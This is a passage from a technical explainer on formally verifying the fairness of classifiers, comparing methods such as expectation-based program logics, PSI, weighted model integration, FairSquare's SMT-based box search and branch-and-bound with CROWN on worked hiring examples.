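A verifier rarely needs the exact values. Suppose it knows a lower bound $\ell$ and an upper bound $u$ for each probability. Boetius and colleagues combine such bounds by interval arithmetic, which for this ratio gives

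$$\frac{\ell_{\text{hired, woman}} \cdot \ell_{\text{man}}}{u_{\text{hired, man}} \cdot u_{\text{woman}}} \;\le\; \text{selection ratio} \;\le\; \frac{u_{\text{hired, woman}} \cdot u_{\text{man}}}{\ell_{\text{hired, man}} \cdot \ell_{\text{woman}}}.$$

A proof of fairness needs a lower bound on the women's hiring rate and an upper bound on the men's, and a proof of unfairness needs the reverse. Lower bounds alone may be enough to prove fairness when nearly everyone is hired, because the men's rate cannot exceed 1. But if both rates are around 10%, lower bounds alone show only that the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is at least about 0.1. A method that computes only lower bounds can still give an upper bound if it is applied to the opposite event. For example, if at least 15% of women are rejected, at most 85% are hired.

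### Working backwards from the outcome

Ordinary program logics start from the postcondition and work backwards to a precondition. In the 1980s Kozen adapted this to probabilistic programs by replacing true-or-false statements with functions that assign a number to each program state. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan, with colleagues, later extended the approach to programs that also contain unspecified choices. The literature calls these functions *expectations*. For a piece of program $S$ and a function $f$ of the final state, $\mathrm{wp}(S, f)$ is the expected final value of $f$, as a function of the state before $S$ runs. (The letters come from "weakest precondition", the corresponding notion in ordinary logic.)

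Four rules cover programs without loops. Writing $[b]$ for 1 if the condition $b$ is true and 0 if it is false, they are

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{wp}(x := e,\; f) &= f \text{ with } e \text{ in place of } x\\
\mathrm{wp}(S_1; S_2,\; f) &= \mathrm{wp}(S_1,\; \mathrm{wp}(S_2, f))\\
\mathrm{wp}(\text{if } b \text{ then } S_1 \text{ else } S_2,\; f) &= [b]\,\mathrm{wp}(S_1, f) + [\text{not } b]\,\mathrm{wp}(S_2, f)\\
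\mathrm{wp}(x \sim p,\; f) &= \textstyle\int f(t)\, p(t)\, dt
\end{aligned}$$

In the last rule, $x$ is a random draw with density $p$, and $f(t)$ is $f$ with $t$ in place of $x$.

To find the women's selection rate, take the program that draws a rank, then draws a woman's experience, and then sets a variable $\mathit{hired}$ to 1 or 0. The final function is $\mathit{hired}$ itself, since its expected value is the probability of being hired. The rule for if-statements turns it into

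$$1 - [\mathit{rank} > 5]\,[\mathit{experience} \le 5].$$

Going back past the draw of experience replaces the second bracket with its probability, $\Phi(-1)$, which leaves $1 - [\mathit{rank} > 5]\,\Phi(-1)$. Going back past the draw of rank gives

$$1 - \Phi(2)\,\Phi(-1) \approx 0.845.$$

This matches the selection rate from the direct calculation, but each step followed mechanically from the program's text. Starting instead from $\mathit{hired} \times [\mathit{woman}]$ and adding the draw of gender at the front gives the joint probability 0.4225.

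These logics can also deal with loops, which is useful for population models. An obvious repair for the negative years of experience in the hiring example is a loop that redraws experience until it is at least zero. To reason about a loop, someone has to supply an *invariant*, a function $I$ of the state that satisfies

$$I = [\text{loop has ended}]\, f + [\text{loop continues}]\,\mathrm{wp}(\text{loop body},\, I).$$

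If the loop ends with probability 1 and $I$ is bounded, $I$ is the exact answer. With "$\ge$" in place of "$=$", $I$ is an upper bound, even if the loop might run forever. With "$\le$", $I$ is a lower bound, but this requires the same two conditions as the exact answer.

Here $f$ is $[\mathit{experience} \le 5]$. The invariant equals $f$ when experience is at least zero and a constant $c$ when it is negative. The equation becomes $c = 0.1359 + 0.0228\,c$, where 0.1359 is the probability that a woman's draw lands between 0 and 5 and 0.0228 is the probability that it is negative. So $c \approx 0.139$, and the share of women with five years or less falls from 15.9% to 13.9%. The selection rate rises to 0.864 for women and slightly, to 0.979, for men, which raises the selection ratio from 0.864 to 0.883. This increase of 0.019 exceeds the program's original margin of 0.014 above the 0.85 threshold,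 so a small defect in a population model can affect the result more than the verifier's precision does.

The difficulty for fairness is that the rules produce integrals and do not evaluate them. The original FairSquare program rejects people whose rank is above 5 and whose experience is at most their rank minus 5. For the women of the hiring example, the same rules give a rejection probability of

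$$\int_5^\infty p(r)\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{r - 15}{5}\right) dr,$$

where $p$ is the density of rank. This has no closed form in terms of $\Phi$, although a computer can approximate it easily. With a dozen attributes there are a dozen nested integrals. The rule for if-statements also adds a term for every branch, and each neuron of a typical neural network is a branch. (The usual neuron, a *ReLU*, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and returns it if positive and 0 otherwise.) A network with 32 of them can produce up to $2^{32}$ terms, about four billion.

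### Exact densities

PSI, a solver by Gehr, Misailovic and Vechev (2016), automates exact inference for probabilistic programs. It uses computer algebra to compute a formula for the exact probability density of a program's results, from which the user can derive any probability or average. Gehr and colleagues report that PSI simplified expressions that the general algebra systems Mathematica and Maple could not. PSI accepts mixtures of discrete and continuous variables but assumes that loops have finite length, according to the project's website, *Exact Inference for Probabilistic Programs*.

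PSI handles decision trees well when each condition compares one attribute with a constant, because the integrals separate, as in the hiring example. Conditions that combine attributes often produce integrals with no closed form, and PSI then either returns an answer containing unsolved integrals or times out. Albarghouthi and colleagues found that, on one population model with correlated attributes, FairSquare solved 11 problems and PSI solved only three, all decision trees. Computing a whole density is also unnecessary for demographic parity, which requires only three probabilities, and bounds on them are usually enough.

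### One path at a time

Sriram Sankaranarayanan and colleagues built a tool in 2013 that computes bounds instead. A *path* is one way through a program's if-statements, and *symbolic execution* collects the conditions an input must meet for the program to follow that path. According to Albarghouthi and colleagues, the tool picks paths by simulating the program, on the assumption that the paths it hits are likely ones. For each path, it bounds the probability that the program follows that path and ends with the property true. Adding more paths tightens the bounds, and the probability of the unexplored paths counts as unknown.

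The hiring program has three paths. For women, "low rank number, hired" has probability 0.023, "experienced, hired" has 0.822, and "rejected" has 0.155. Suppose the tool has explored only the last two. The women's selection rate is then at least 0.822 and, because the probability of rejection is 0.155, at most 0.845. For men, the same two paths give a rate between 0.955 and 0.978. The selection ratio therefore lies between $0.822/0.978 \approx 0.841$ and $0.845/0.955 \approx 0.885$. These bounds are enough to decide whether the ratio meets a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9, but a threshold of 0.85 requires exploring the third path.

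This works well for programs in which a few paths account for most of the probability, but a neural network may spread its probability over a vast number of paths. The tool bounded probabilities for three loop-free programs with thousands of paths, taking under two hours for each. It can handle loops by exploring runs with more and more repetitions.

Slanted boundaries are a second problem. If all the conditions are linear, the inputs that follow a given path form a *polytope*, a region with flat sides. The tool bounds the polytope's probability using one box inside it and another around it. With two attributes spread evenly over a unit square, the region where they sum to at most 1 has probability 0.5. The largest box inside it has probability 0.25, and the smallest box around it has probability 1. With five attributes, the true probability is 1/120, and the boxes give 1/3125 and 1. Cutting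 the region into smaller pieces narrows the gap, but the number of pieces needed grows quickly with the number of attributes. In the FairSquare tests, this tool did no better than PSI on the population model mentioned above.

### Probabilities attached to regions

*Abstract interpretation* replaces exact program states with simpler sets that contain them, such as FairQuant's intervals for a neuron's output. These sets show which outputs are possible but not how probable they are. This limitation motivated *Probabilistic Program Abstractions* (2017), which makes the abstraction a probabilistic program.

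David Monniaux had already combined the two ideas in 2000, by attaching a probability to each region and propagating the regions through the program. Suppose an analysis divides experience at 4 and 8 years and rank at 10. It proves that the hiring program accepts everyone with more than 8 years, which is 65.5% of women, and rejects everyone with at most 4 years and a rank above 10, which is 10.7% of women. Everyone else falls in a region that contains both decisions. The women's selection rate is therefore between 0.655 and 0.893, and the same regions put the men's between 0.919 and 0.987. The resulting interval for the selection ratio, 0.66 to 0.97, is correct but too wide to show whether the program meets any of the usual thresholds. Dividing both attributes at 5 would give the exact answer, but for a neural network nobody knows in advance where to divide.

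An analysis in this style may also merge regions to limit their number, which lets it handle loops and large programs. Albarghouthi and colleagues point out that Monniaux's techniques give up precision for speed in this way, whereas FairSquare keeps improving its bounds until it reaches a proof.

Zhang and Wiklicky (2026), in *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, apply the framework to neural networks and propose two new approximations. The first fits a smooth curve to the input probabilities and computes how a layer transforms it. In their example, they fit 13 data points with a sum of three bell-shaped curves, choosing the centres by trying all 286 possible triples, and the layer computes $2x + 1$. The value of the new curve at $x$ is the value of the old one at $(x-1)/2$. For a density, this should also be divided by 2,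 since stretching a curve to twice its width doubles the area under it. The fitted curve already has an area of about 2.3 before the layer is applied, so it would need rescaling before it could be used to calculate a selection rate. The formula also requires an invertible layer, which rules out ReLU because it sends every negative number to 0.

The second approximation groups the inputs into clusters and follows only the centre of each. In one example, the centres of two clusters, each with probability 1/2, have first outputs of about −0.39 and 0.39. If the network hired people with a first output above 0.5, this method would estimate a selection rate of zero, although the true outputs range up to 2. Monniaux's regions would leave such cases undecided. A sound verifier cannot rely on the estimate from the centres without an error bound.

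### Integrating over logical formulas

*Weighted model integration* describes the program and the population in a common language. One part is a logical formula built from yes-or-no variables and linear inequalities. The other is a weight function, which plays the role of a probability density but need not add up to 1. Each consistent way of making the formula's basic statements true or false picks out a polytope. The weighted model integral is the sum, over all the ways that satisfy the formula, of the weight integrated over the polytope:

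$$\mathrm{WMI}(\Delta, w) = \sum_{\mu \text{ satisfying } \Delta} \int_{\mu} w_\mu(x)\, dx.$$

*Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) illustrates this with two numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no variable $A$. If $A$ is true, $x + y$ must be at most 1. If $A$ is false, $x + y$ can be on either side of 1. The weight is $x$ when $A$ is true, $xy$ when $A$ is false and $x + y$ is at most 1, and $y$ when $A$ is false and $x + y$ is greater than 1. The integrals over these three cases are 1/6, 1/24 and 1/3, for a total of 13/24, so the probability that $A$ is true is $(1/6)/(13/24) = 4/13$.

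Demographic parity needs four such integrals. If $W$ is the formula for "woman" and $H$ the formula for "hired", the selection ratio is

$$\frac{\mathrm{WMI}(W \wedge H, w)\,/\,\mathrm{WMI}(W, w)}{\mathrm{WMI}(\neg W \wedge H, w)\,/\,\mathrm{WMI}(\neg W, w)}.$$

This approach is attractive because it is general. Decision trees, random forests, ReLU networks and majority votes among several models all translate exactly into such formulas, and the population model can itself be a machine-learning model trained on data. However, most exact solvers require piecewise polynomial weights. A normal distribution does not have that form, so the solver either approximates it or estimates the integrals by random sampling.

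Morettin and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts whether someone earns more than $35,000 from their weekly hours, experience and hourly wage. The network had two hidden layers of eight neurons and did not take gender as an input. They trained it once on artificial data in which women received lower hourly wages and once on data without that bias, and computed its exact fairness throughout training. On the biased data, the selection ratio fell sharply as the network became more accurate. The network trained on unbiased data failed to give a higher score when one of the inputs went up, over about 20% of the input space.

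The running time depends on the number of polytopes, which is determined mainly by the number of neurons, and on the work of integrating over each polytope, which is determined mainly by the number of attributes. In a larger test, with 96 neurons and only three inputs, the solver had to find the probability that the prediction changes within a small neighbourhood of a given point. For neighbourhoods of radius 0.1, this took 276 seconds on average. Working out beforehand which neurons are always on or always off in the neighbourhood cut the time to 71 seconds. For the hardest points at radius 0.2, the average was about 84 minutes. A second shortcut, dividing the problem into parts and stopping once their sum passes the threshold, reduced that to 46 minutes. Checking demographic parity for a network of this size would probably take much longer, because it concerns the whole population.

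### Yes-or-no attributes

If every attribute is a yes-or-no variable, computing probabilities requires no integration. In *stochastic satisfiability*, a logical formula has a prefix that specifies how each variable gets its value. A random variable is true with probability $p$. The formula's probability is $p$ times its probability with the variable set to true, plus $1-p$ times its probability with the variable set to false. For an *existential* variable, the solver picks whichever value makes the formula's probability larger.

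Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2021), in *Justicia*, introduced a verifier based on this problem. Their example is a decision tree for health insurance. It accepts a person with high fitness whose income passes a low bar, and a person with lower fitness whose income passes a high bar. With $F$ for high fitness, $I$ for passing the low bar and $J$ for passing the high one, the formula for acceptance is

$$(\neg F \vee I) \wedge (F \vee J).$$

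Among people over 40, the probabilities of $F$, $I$ and $J$ are 0.01, 0.99 and 0.18. The selection rate is therefore $0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.99 \times 0.18 \approx 0.19$ (the paper reports 0.18, perhaps from unrounded figures). Among younger people the three probabilities are 0.82, 0.88 and 0.01, so their selection rate is about 0.72. The selection ratio is about 0.26, even though the tree does not use age.

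Ghosh and colleagues also run the example with the same probabilities for everyone, which gives both groups a selection rate of 0.43 and removes the bias. The calculation treats the attributes as independent within each age group. The two income tests are dependent, but this does not affect the result because the tree applies only one of them to any given person. Where such dependence matters, the user has to add constraints or extra variables.

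Existential variables are useful when there are many groups, such as every combination of race, sex and age band. Making the protected attributes existential lets the solver search for the group with the highest selection rate without a separate calculation for each combination. Running the same search on the formula for rejection finds the group with the lowest selection rate. However, the basic version of this search gives each other attribute a single probability for the whole population, so it detects only differences that come from the program's direct use of protected attributes. For the insurance tree, it would find no difference in selection rates between groups.

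Ghosh and colleagues claim that, unlike their own method, FairSquare and VeriFair do not generalise to attributes with more than two values or to combinations of attributes, but FairSquare can cover several groups with a longer condition.

### Loops, continuous attributes and non-linear functions

The methods differ in the programs they accept as well as in their results:

| Method | Result | Loops | Continuous attributes | Non-linear functions |
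|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation-based logics | Formula, often with integrals | Yes, with an invariant | Yes | Yes, inside the integrals |
| PSI | Exact density | Finite length only | Yes | If the integrals can be solved |
| Path-by-path execution | Lower and upper bounds | Yes, by exploring longer paths | Yes | No |
| Monniaux's abstract interpretation | Bounds, often loose | Yes, by merging regions | Yes | Yes, with looser bounds |
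| Weighted model integration | Exact, for polynomial weights | Only if unrolled | Yes | Approximated by linear pieces |
| Justicia | Exact, for the stated probabilities | No | Only as yes-or-no tests | Only as yes-or-no tests |

The restriction on non-linear functions is less serious for classifiers because a sigmoid at the end of the network can be left out. Many networks end with this S-shaped function, which turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. It is increasing, so a cut-off of 0.5 on its output is the same as a cut-off of 0 on the score, and Morettin and colleagues omit it. Methods limited to linear conditions still have to approximate a sigmoid in the middle of a network. The verdict then applies to the original network only if the verifier also bounds the approximation error.

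## Adding up boxes with a logic solver

FairSquare, the first fairness verifier, bounds probabilities with boxes, as Sankaranarayanan's tool did. But it puts all of a program's paths into one logical formula and keeps adding boxes until the bounds are tight enough for a verdict. The verdict is certain, and Albarghouthi and colleagues proved that FairSquare eventually reaches one except in borderline cases.

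### From program to formula

The paper's own example is the original of the hiring program, with ethnicity in place of gender:

```
population model
    ethnicity:   normal(0, 10); above 10 counts as minority
    rank:        normal(25, 10), plus 5 for the minority
    experience:  normal(10, 5)

decision program
    rank at most 5, or experience minus rank above -5:  hire
    anything else:                                      reject
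```

Modeling ethnicity with a bell curve is odd, but it only serves to put about 16% of applicants in the minority. Minority applicants have as much experience as everyone else, but their colleges rank five places lower on average. The fairness condition requires their selection rate to exceed $1 - \epsilon$ times the majority's, where the tolerance $\epsilon$ is 0.1.

FairSquare first translates both programs into logic. Let $e$, $c$ and $y$ be the random draws for ethnicity, college rank and experience, and $c'$ the rank after the adjustment. The population model becomes

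$$(e > 10 \Rightarrow c' = c + 5) \;\wedge\; (e \le 10 \Rightarrow c' = c),$$

and the decision program becomes

$$\mathit{hire} \Leftrightarrow (c' \le 5 \;\vee\; y - c' > -5).$$

These formulas leave out the bell curves, which FairSquare stores separately. To describe the majority applicants who get hired, it joins the two formulas with "$\mathit{hire}$ and $e \le 10$". It then eliminates every variable that the programs compute and do not draw at random, here $c'$ and $\mathit{hire}$. What remains is a condition on the three draws alone:

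$$\varphi \;=\; e \le 10 \;\wedge\; (c \le 5 \;\vee\; y - c > -5).$$

Geometrically, $\varphi$ is a region in three-dimensional space. The probability that a random applicant belongs to the majority and gets hired is the region's *weighted volume*, which counts each point in proportion to its probability density:

$$\Pr[\text{hired and majority}] = \int_{\varphi} p_e(e)\, p_c(c)\, p_y(y)\; de\, dc\, dy.$$

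The draws have to be independent of each other, but the population model can create dependence afterwards, as it does here by adding 5 to the minority's rank. If an attribute is normally distributed and its mean is another attribute $x$, the model can draw it with mean 0 and then add $x$. The model can also include yes-or-no attributes. For example, the benchmark programs represent sex as a number between 0 and 2, where a number below 1 means "woman".

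### Finding the boxes

No general method computes such integrals exactly, and even the ordinary volume of a polytope is #P-hard to compute. A box is easy, however. The draws are independent, so its probability is a product with one factor per variable. If variable $i$ runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$ and has cumulative distribution function $F_i$,

$$\Pr[\text{box}] = \prod_i \big(F_i(u_i) - F_i(l_i)\big).$$

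Any distribution with a computable $F_i$ will do, including the normal distribution.

FairSquare finds its boxes with an *SMT solver* called Z3. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". Given a logical formula that contains arithmetic, such a solver looks for values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. Applied directly to $\varphi$, it would return a single applicant, who has probability zero. FairSquare instead makes the limits of the box the unknowns and requires every point between them to satisfy $\varphi$:

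$$l < u \;\wedge\; \forall x.\; (l \le x \le u \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(x)),$$

where $l$, $u$ and $x$ each have one component per variable. In the hiring example the second part simplifies to

$$u_e \le 10 \;\wedge\; (u_c \le 5 \;\vee\; l_y - u_c > -5).$$

Only the corner of the box with the worst college rank and the least experience needs checking, because if the program hires the applicant at that corner, it hires everyone else in the box.

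Each solution is a box inside the region. FairSquare adds the box's probability to a running total and, to avoid counting anything twice, requires each later box to lie entirely to one side of it in at least one variable. The total is therefore always a lower bound on the region's probability. Running the same search on "not $\varphi$" and subtracting the result from 1 gives an upper bound.

Here are four boxes of hired majority applicants, chosen by hand:

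| College rank | Years of experience | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| at most 5 | any | 0.019 |
| 5 to 15 | above 10 | 0.057 |
| 15 to 20 | above 15 | 0.020 |
| 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 | 0.013 |

They add up to 0.109. Outside the region, one box holds the whole minority (0.159), and three more hold rejected majority applicants: those with a rank above 25 and at most 20 years of experience (0.411), those with a rank of 15 to 25 and at most 10 years (0.144), and those with a rank of 20 to 25 and 10 to 15 years (0.055). These four total about 0.77, so the probability lies between 0.11 and 0.23. Its exact value is 0.156.

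The boundary between hired and rejected applicants is a slanted line, which boxes can only approximate with a staircase. No finite number of boxes fills the region exactly, but a fine enough staircase is enough to decide whether the program is fair. If each step is five college ranks wide, the upper bound on the selection ratio is about 1.00, which is too loose to decide. Halving the step width lowers the bound to 0.70, which proves the program unfair at a threshold of 0.9. This takes 11 boxes for the hired majority and 11 for the rejected minority. The true ratio is about 0.48, since the program hires 9.0% of the minority and 18.6% of the majority.

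The version that Bastani and colleagues adapted for VeriFair uses the test "experience above 5" instead of the slanted one. For either gender, two boxes exactly cover the hired applicants. One contains everyone with a rank of at most 5, and the other contains everyone with a higher rank number and more than five years of experience. A single box covers the rejected applicants, so the upper and lower bounds meet without a staircase.

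### The repaired program

Albarghouthi and colleagues traced the unfairness to the importance of college rank and changed the test to "five times experience, minus rank, above −5". FairSquare then proved the program fair at the same tolerance. The new ratio, calculated directly, is about 0.95. The repaired program hires 82% of the minority and 87% of the majority. But its overall hiring rate rises from 17% to 86%, so an employer with a fixed number of jobs could not use it.

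*Weighted model integration* gives the same two answers with less certainty. *Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness* (2023) estimated the ratio itself with a random-sampling integrator, whereas FairSquare checks only whether the ratio passes the threshold. The original program failed at a tolerance of 0.1, and the repaired one was fair "with high probability", but the integrator had no statistical guarantee on its relative error.

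A better repair would change as few decisions as possible. *Fairness, Correctness, and Automation* (Drews 2020), a dissertation by one of FairSquare's authors, describes DIGITS, a tool that searches for such a repair. DIGITS draws a sample of applicants, tries different sets of decisions for them, and looks for a program that produces each set. A verifier such as FairSquare checks each candidate program, and DIGITS keeps the fair one whose decisions differ least often from the original's.

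### Steering towards probable boxes

An SMT solver can return any solution, including one of little use. In the hiring example, it could return a box of applicants whose college rank lies between −1,000 and −999. This box satisfies "rank at most 5" but has almost no probability, and the search could keep collecting such boxes forever. Ideally, the solver would return the box with the highest probability, but Albarghouthi and colleagues knew of no tool that could maximise an objective containing integrals of densities.

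Their solution was to give the solver a rough picture of each density. They replace the bell curve with a step function, a row of flat bars. The area under the bars between two limits needs only addition, multiplication by constants, and minimums and maximums, all of which the solver can handle. If bar $i$ has height $h_i$ and runs from $a_i$ to $b_i$, the approximate probability of the interval from $l$ to $u$ is

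$$\delta = \sum_i h_i \cdot \max\big(\min(b_i, u) - \max(a_i, l),\; 0\big).$$

FairSquare looks for a box in which $\delta$ is at least $t$ for every variable. It starts with $t = 1$ and multiplies $t$ by a fixed factor below 1 whenever no box qualifies. A minimum for the product of the $\delta$s would be a better guide to the box's probability, but multiplying unknowns would make the problem non-linear and much slower to solve. Once FairSquare finds a box, it extends the box as far as possible in one direction at a time, to infinity if nothing limits it.

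The bars affect only the choice of boxes. FairSquare always computes a box's probability from the real distribution, so a poor approximation slows the verification but cannot cause a wrong verdict.

Both techniques mattered in practice. On two of the test problems, FairSquare ran without stretching its boxes and with either no step function or a single flat bar. After 30 rounds, the lower bound on the selection ratio was still below 0.01 and the upper bound was still above 4. With stretching, five bars gave better bounds sooner than one bar, but the difference was small.

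### Why the search ends

The total can only grow, and Albarghouthi and colleagues proved that it converges to the exact probability. Suppose it did not. Some part of the region with positive probability would then stay uncovered forever, and that part would contain a box $H$. The boxes that FairSquare finds do not overlap, so their approximate probabilities have a finite sum and must shrink towards zero. The minimum size $t$ must therefore fall too, eventually below the size of $H$. But FairSquare lowers $t$ only when no box of the current size is left, so it would have to cover at least part of $H$ before lowering $t$ again, which contradicts $H$ staying uncovered.

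The theorem applies only to programs that have no loops, or have loops with a fixed limit that FairSquare can write out in full, and their tests may use only polynomials. Formulas of this kind are decidable, so a solver can in principle always find a box if one exists. A ReLU network qualifies, but a network with sigmoids inside does not. The argument also covers only the range where the bars have positive height. A normal distribution extends beyond any such range, so convergence over the whole space requires infinitely many interleaved searches, each on its own piece of the space.

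In the 2017 paper, convergence guarantees a verdict provided that no comparison in the fairness condition is exactly at its threshold. Drews later required only that the condition stay true, or stay false, when all the probabilities change by a small enough amount. Suppose the condition covers two minority groups, and one has a ratio exactly at the threshold while the other is far below it. The second ratio makes the program fail however the first comparison turns out, but only the later definition guarantees that FairSquare will reach that verdict. Neither definition limits how long FairSquare may take.

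Rounding can cause errors in any such program. FairSquare calculates with exact fractions except for the values of $F_i$, which it rounds so that each box's probability comes out slightly too low. This keeps the bounds valid, but there is a small chance that the program never finishes on a very close case.

The list of boxes also serves as a certificate. Albarghouthi and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that an outsider can recompute the boxes' probabilities and check that each box lies in the right region without repeating the search.

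### The 2017 tests

Albarghouthi and colleagues trained 11 classifiers on a widely used income dataset to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. These were four decision trees with 4 to 44 conditions, four linear classifiers (support vector machines) with 3 to 6 attributes, and three neural networks with one or two hidden neurons. They also modified one tree and one linear classifier to favour women, which made 13 classifiers in total.

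The evaluation also used three population models fitted to the same data. The first treated all attributes as independent. The second was a simple Bayesian network, in which some attributes depend on others. The third added the constraint that nobody's years of education exceed their age. This made 39 problems, each with a threshold of 0.85. For each problem, FairSquare had 15 minutes to simplify the formula and another 15 to search for boxes.

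FairSquare solved 32 of them, proving 21 programs fair and 11 unfair. The table gives a selection, with the total time for both stages. It shows the last bounds on the ratio where the search ran out of time.

| Classifier | Independent attributes | Bayesian network | Network with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 4 conditions | fair, 2 s | unfair, 3 s | unfair, 9 s |
| Tree, 44 conditions | fair, 73 s | unfair, 273 s | unfair, 706 s |
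| Linear, 4 attributes | fair, 4 s | unfair, 16 s | unfair, 54 s |
| Linear, 4 attributes, modified | fair, 4 s | fair, 19 s | fair, 97 s |
| Linear, 6 attributes | 0.02 to 35.3 | 0.09 to 3.03 | no bounds |
| Neural, 2 inputs, 2 hidden neurons | fair, 30 s | fair, 244 s | fair, 252 s |
| Neural, 3 inputs, 2 hidden neurons | 0.03 to 675 | 0.00 to 5.24 | no bounds |

"No bounds" means that simplifying the formula alone took more than 15 minutes. According to the paper's text, the largest tree timed out on the plain Bayesian network, with a ratio between 0.70 and 0.88, but the paper's table lists a proof of unfairness, and the total of 32 includes that proof. Counting only people aged 18 or over made some problems harder. For the modified linear classifier on the plain Bayesian network, the bounds were still 0.82 and 1.12 when time ran out.

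The four-attribute linear classifier is simple enough to check by hand. Albarghouthi and colleagues printed the code of the modified classifier in the early version of the paper, and the classifier depends almost entirely on capital gains. Without the modification, it predicts a high income for anyone with gains above about $3,840. The Bayesian network draws women's gains from a bell curve with mean $568 and standard deviation $4,924, and men's from one with mean $1,329 and standard deviation $8,326. About 25% of women and 38% of men are therefore above the cut-off, a ratio of 0.66, which agrees with the verdict "unfair". The modification lowers the women's cut-off to about $1,920 and raises the ratio to 1.03.

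In this population model, about 45% of women have negative capital gains. In the dataset, nobody has negative capital gains and most people have zero. FairSquare's proof is conclusive about the model but provides little information about real earners.

The neural networks were tiny even for 2017, and the largest in the benchmark had 37 parameters by Bastani and colleagues' count. About 76% of the people in the dataset have low incomes, so always answering "low" would have been more accurate than any of the three networks, which were right 65% to 74% of the time.

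### General tools on the same problems

The authors gave the same 39 problems to PSI and to Sankaranarayanan's path-by-path tool. The early version of the paper lists the results for each program, 13 per population model:

| Population model | FairSquare | PSI | Path-by-path tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attributes | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| Bayesian network | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Network with constraint | 10 | 0 | 0 |

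PSI was often the better choice when the attributes were independent. It solved the six-attribute linear classifier in a quarter of a second, while FairSquare still had bounds of 0.02 and 35.3 after 15 minutes. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so the answer has a simple formula. PSI lost its advantage when the attributes depended on each other.

FairSquare did badly on the path-by-path tool's own test programs. For the three with thousands of paths, it could not finish simplifying the formulas in two hours. Two others have loops that run for up to 5 and 10 rounds, but FairSquare could handle only 4 and 7 rounds, respectively. No run of either program ends that early, so FairSquare had nothing to measure. Putting every path into one formula works for a small classifier, but for a program with thousands of paths it is better to examine the most likely paths first.

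The same weakness affects neural networks, in which each ReLU neuron doubles the number of possible paths. Drews acknowledged in 2020 that the encodings had not scaled well to these networks. Later verifiers dropped the SMT solver. VeriFair used random samples instead of boxes, while branch-and-bound methods kept the boxes but found them by repeatedly splitting the input space.

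## Splitting the input space of a neural network

FairSquare was slow because it used a logic solver to find each box. *Branch and bound*, which FairQuant used to check dependency fairness, takes less computation because it bounds the program's output on a whole box and cuts the box in two if the bounds are inconclusive. In the January 2025 version of their paper, Boetius and colleagues applied branch and bound to probabilities. Within a minute, their verifier, PV (Probabilistic Verification), solves several problems that FairSquare could not solve in 15 minutes.

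### Bounding a network's output

Take a network with two inputs, experience $x$ and a test score $t$, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. It has two ReLU neurons, $a$ and $b$, and hires anyone whose final score $s$ is at least 0:

$$a = \max(0,\, x+t), \qquad b = \max(0,\, x-t), \qquad s = a - b - 0.7.$$

The network is small enough to solve by hand. It hires exactly the applicants with $t \ge 0.35$ and $x + t \ge 0.7$. If all combinations of $x$ and $t$ are equally likely, that is 58.9% of applicants.

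*Interval arithmetic* computes a lower and an upper limit for each quantity from the limits of the quantities before it. Consider the box in which $x$ and $t$ both lie between 0.5 and 1. The sum $x+t$ lies in $[1, 2]$, and so does $a$. The difference $x-t$ lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, so $b$ lies in $[0, 0.5]$. The lowest possible score combines the smallest $a$ with the largest $b$, and the highest does the opposite:

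$$s \in [\,1 - 0.5 - 0.7,\;\; 2 - 0 - 0.7\,] = [-0.2,\; 1.3].$$

The interval contains 0, so the box stays undecided, even though the lowest true score in it is 0.3 and the network hires everyone in it. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons depending on the same $x$. It combines the smallest $a$, which requires $x = 0.5$, with the largest $b$, which requires $x = 1$, and no applicant has both.

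CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, avoids much of this loss by bounding the output with linear functions of the inputs. The obstacle is the bend in each ReLU. If a neuron's input $z$ keeps the same sign throughout the box, the bend does not matter and the neuron is already linear. Otherwise $z$ ranges from some $l < 0$ to some $u > 0$, and CROWN encloses the neuron between two straight lines:

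$$\lambda z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad \lambda = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |l| \ge |u| \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the example, $a$ equals $x + t$ exactly, and $b$ is at most $0.5(x - t) + 0.25$. Substituting both into the score gives

$$s \;\ge\; (x + t) - 0.5(x - t) - 0.25 - 0.7 \;=\; 0.5x + 1.5t - 0.95.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $x = t = 0.5$, where it equals 0.05, so the network hires everyone in the box. Proving this with interval arithmetic requires first splitting the box in two, for example at $x = 0.75$.

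In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and substitutes backwards, one layer at a time, until only the inputs remain. It can do this for many boxes at once on parallel hardware. It also handles other activation functions, such as the sigmoid, using lines chosen to suit each function.

Splitting a box usually tightens the bounds, but not always. Boetius and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose input ranges from −3 to 2, for which CROWN's lower bound is 0. If the range shrinks to −1 to 2, CROWN switches to the other lower line and the bound drops to −1. They proved that the bounds still converge to the true output as a box shrinks to a point.

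### The PV algorithm

To check demographic parity, PV needs four probabilities, such as the probability that an applicant is a woman and gets hired. It expresses each event as a number that is at least 0 exactly when the event happens. For a combined event, this is the smaller of two such numbers, one for "woman" and one for "hired". For each of the four events in parallel, PV then works as follows:

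1. Start with a single box that holds every possible input, and with the bounds 0 and 1 on the event's probability.
2. Select a batch of the most probable undecided boxes.
3. Use CROWN to bound the event's number on each of them.
4. If the event happens everywhere in a box, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If it happens nowhere in the box, subtract that probability from the upper bound.
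5. Combine the four pairs of bounds into an interval for the selection ratio. Stop if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. Otherwise cut the undecided boxes in two and return to step 2.

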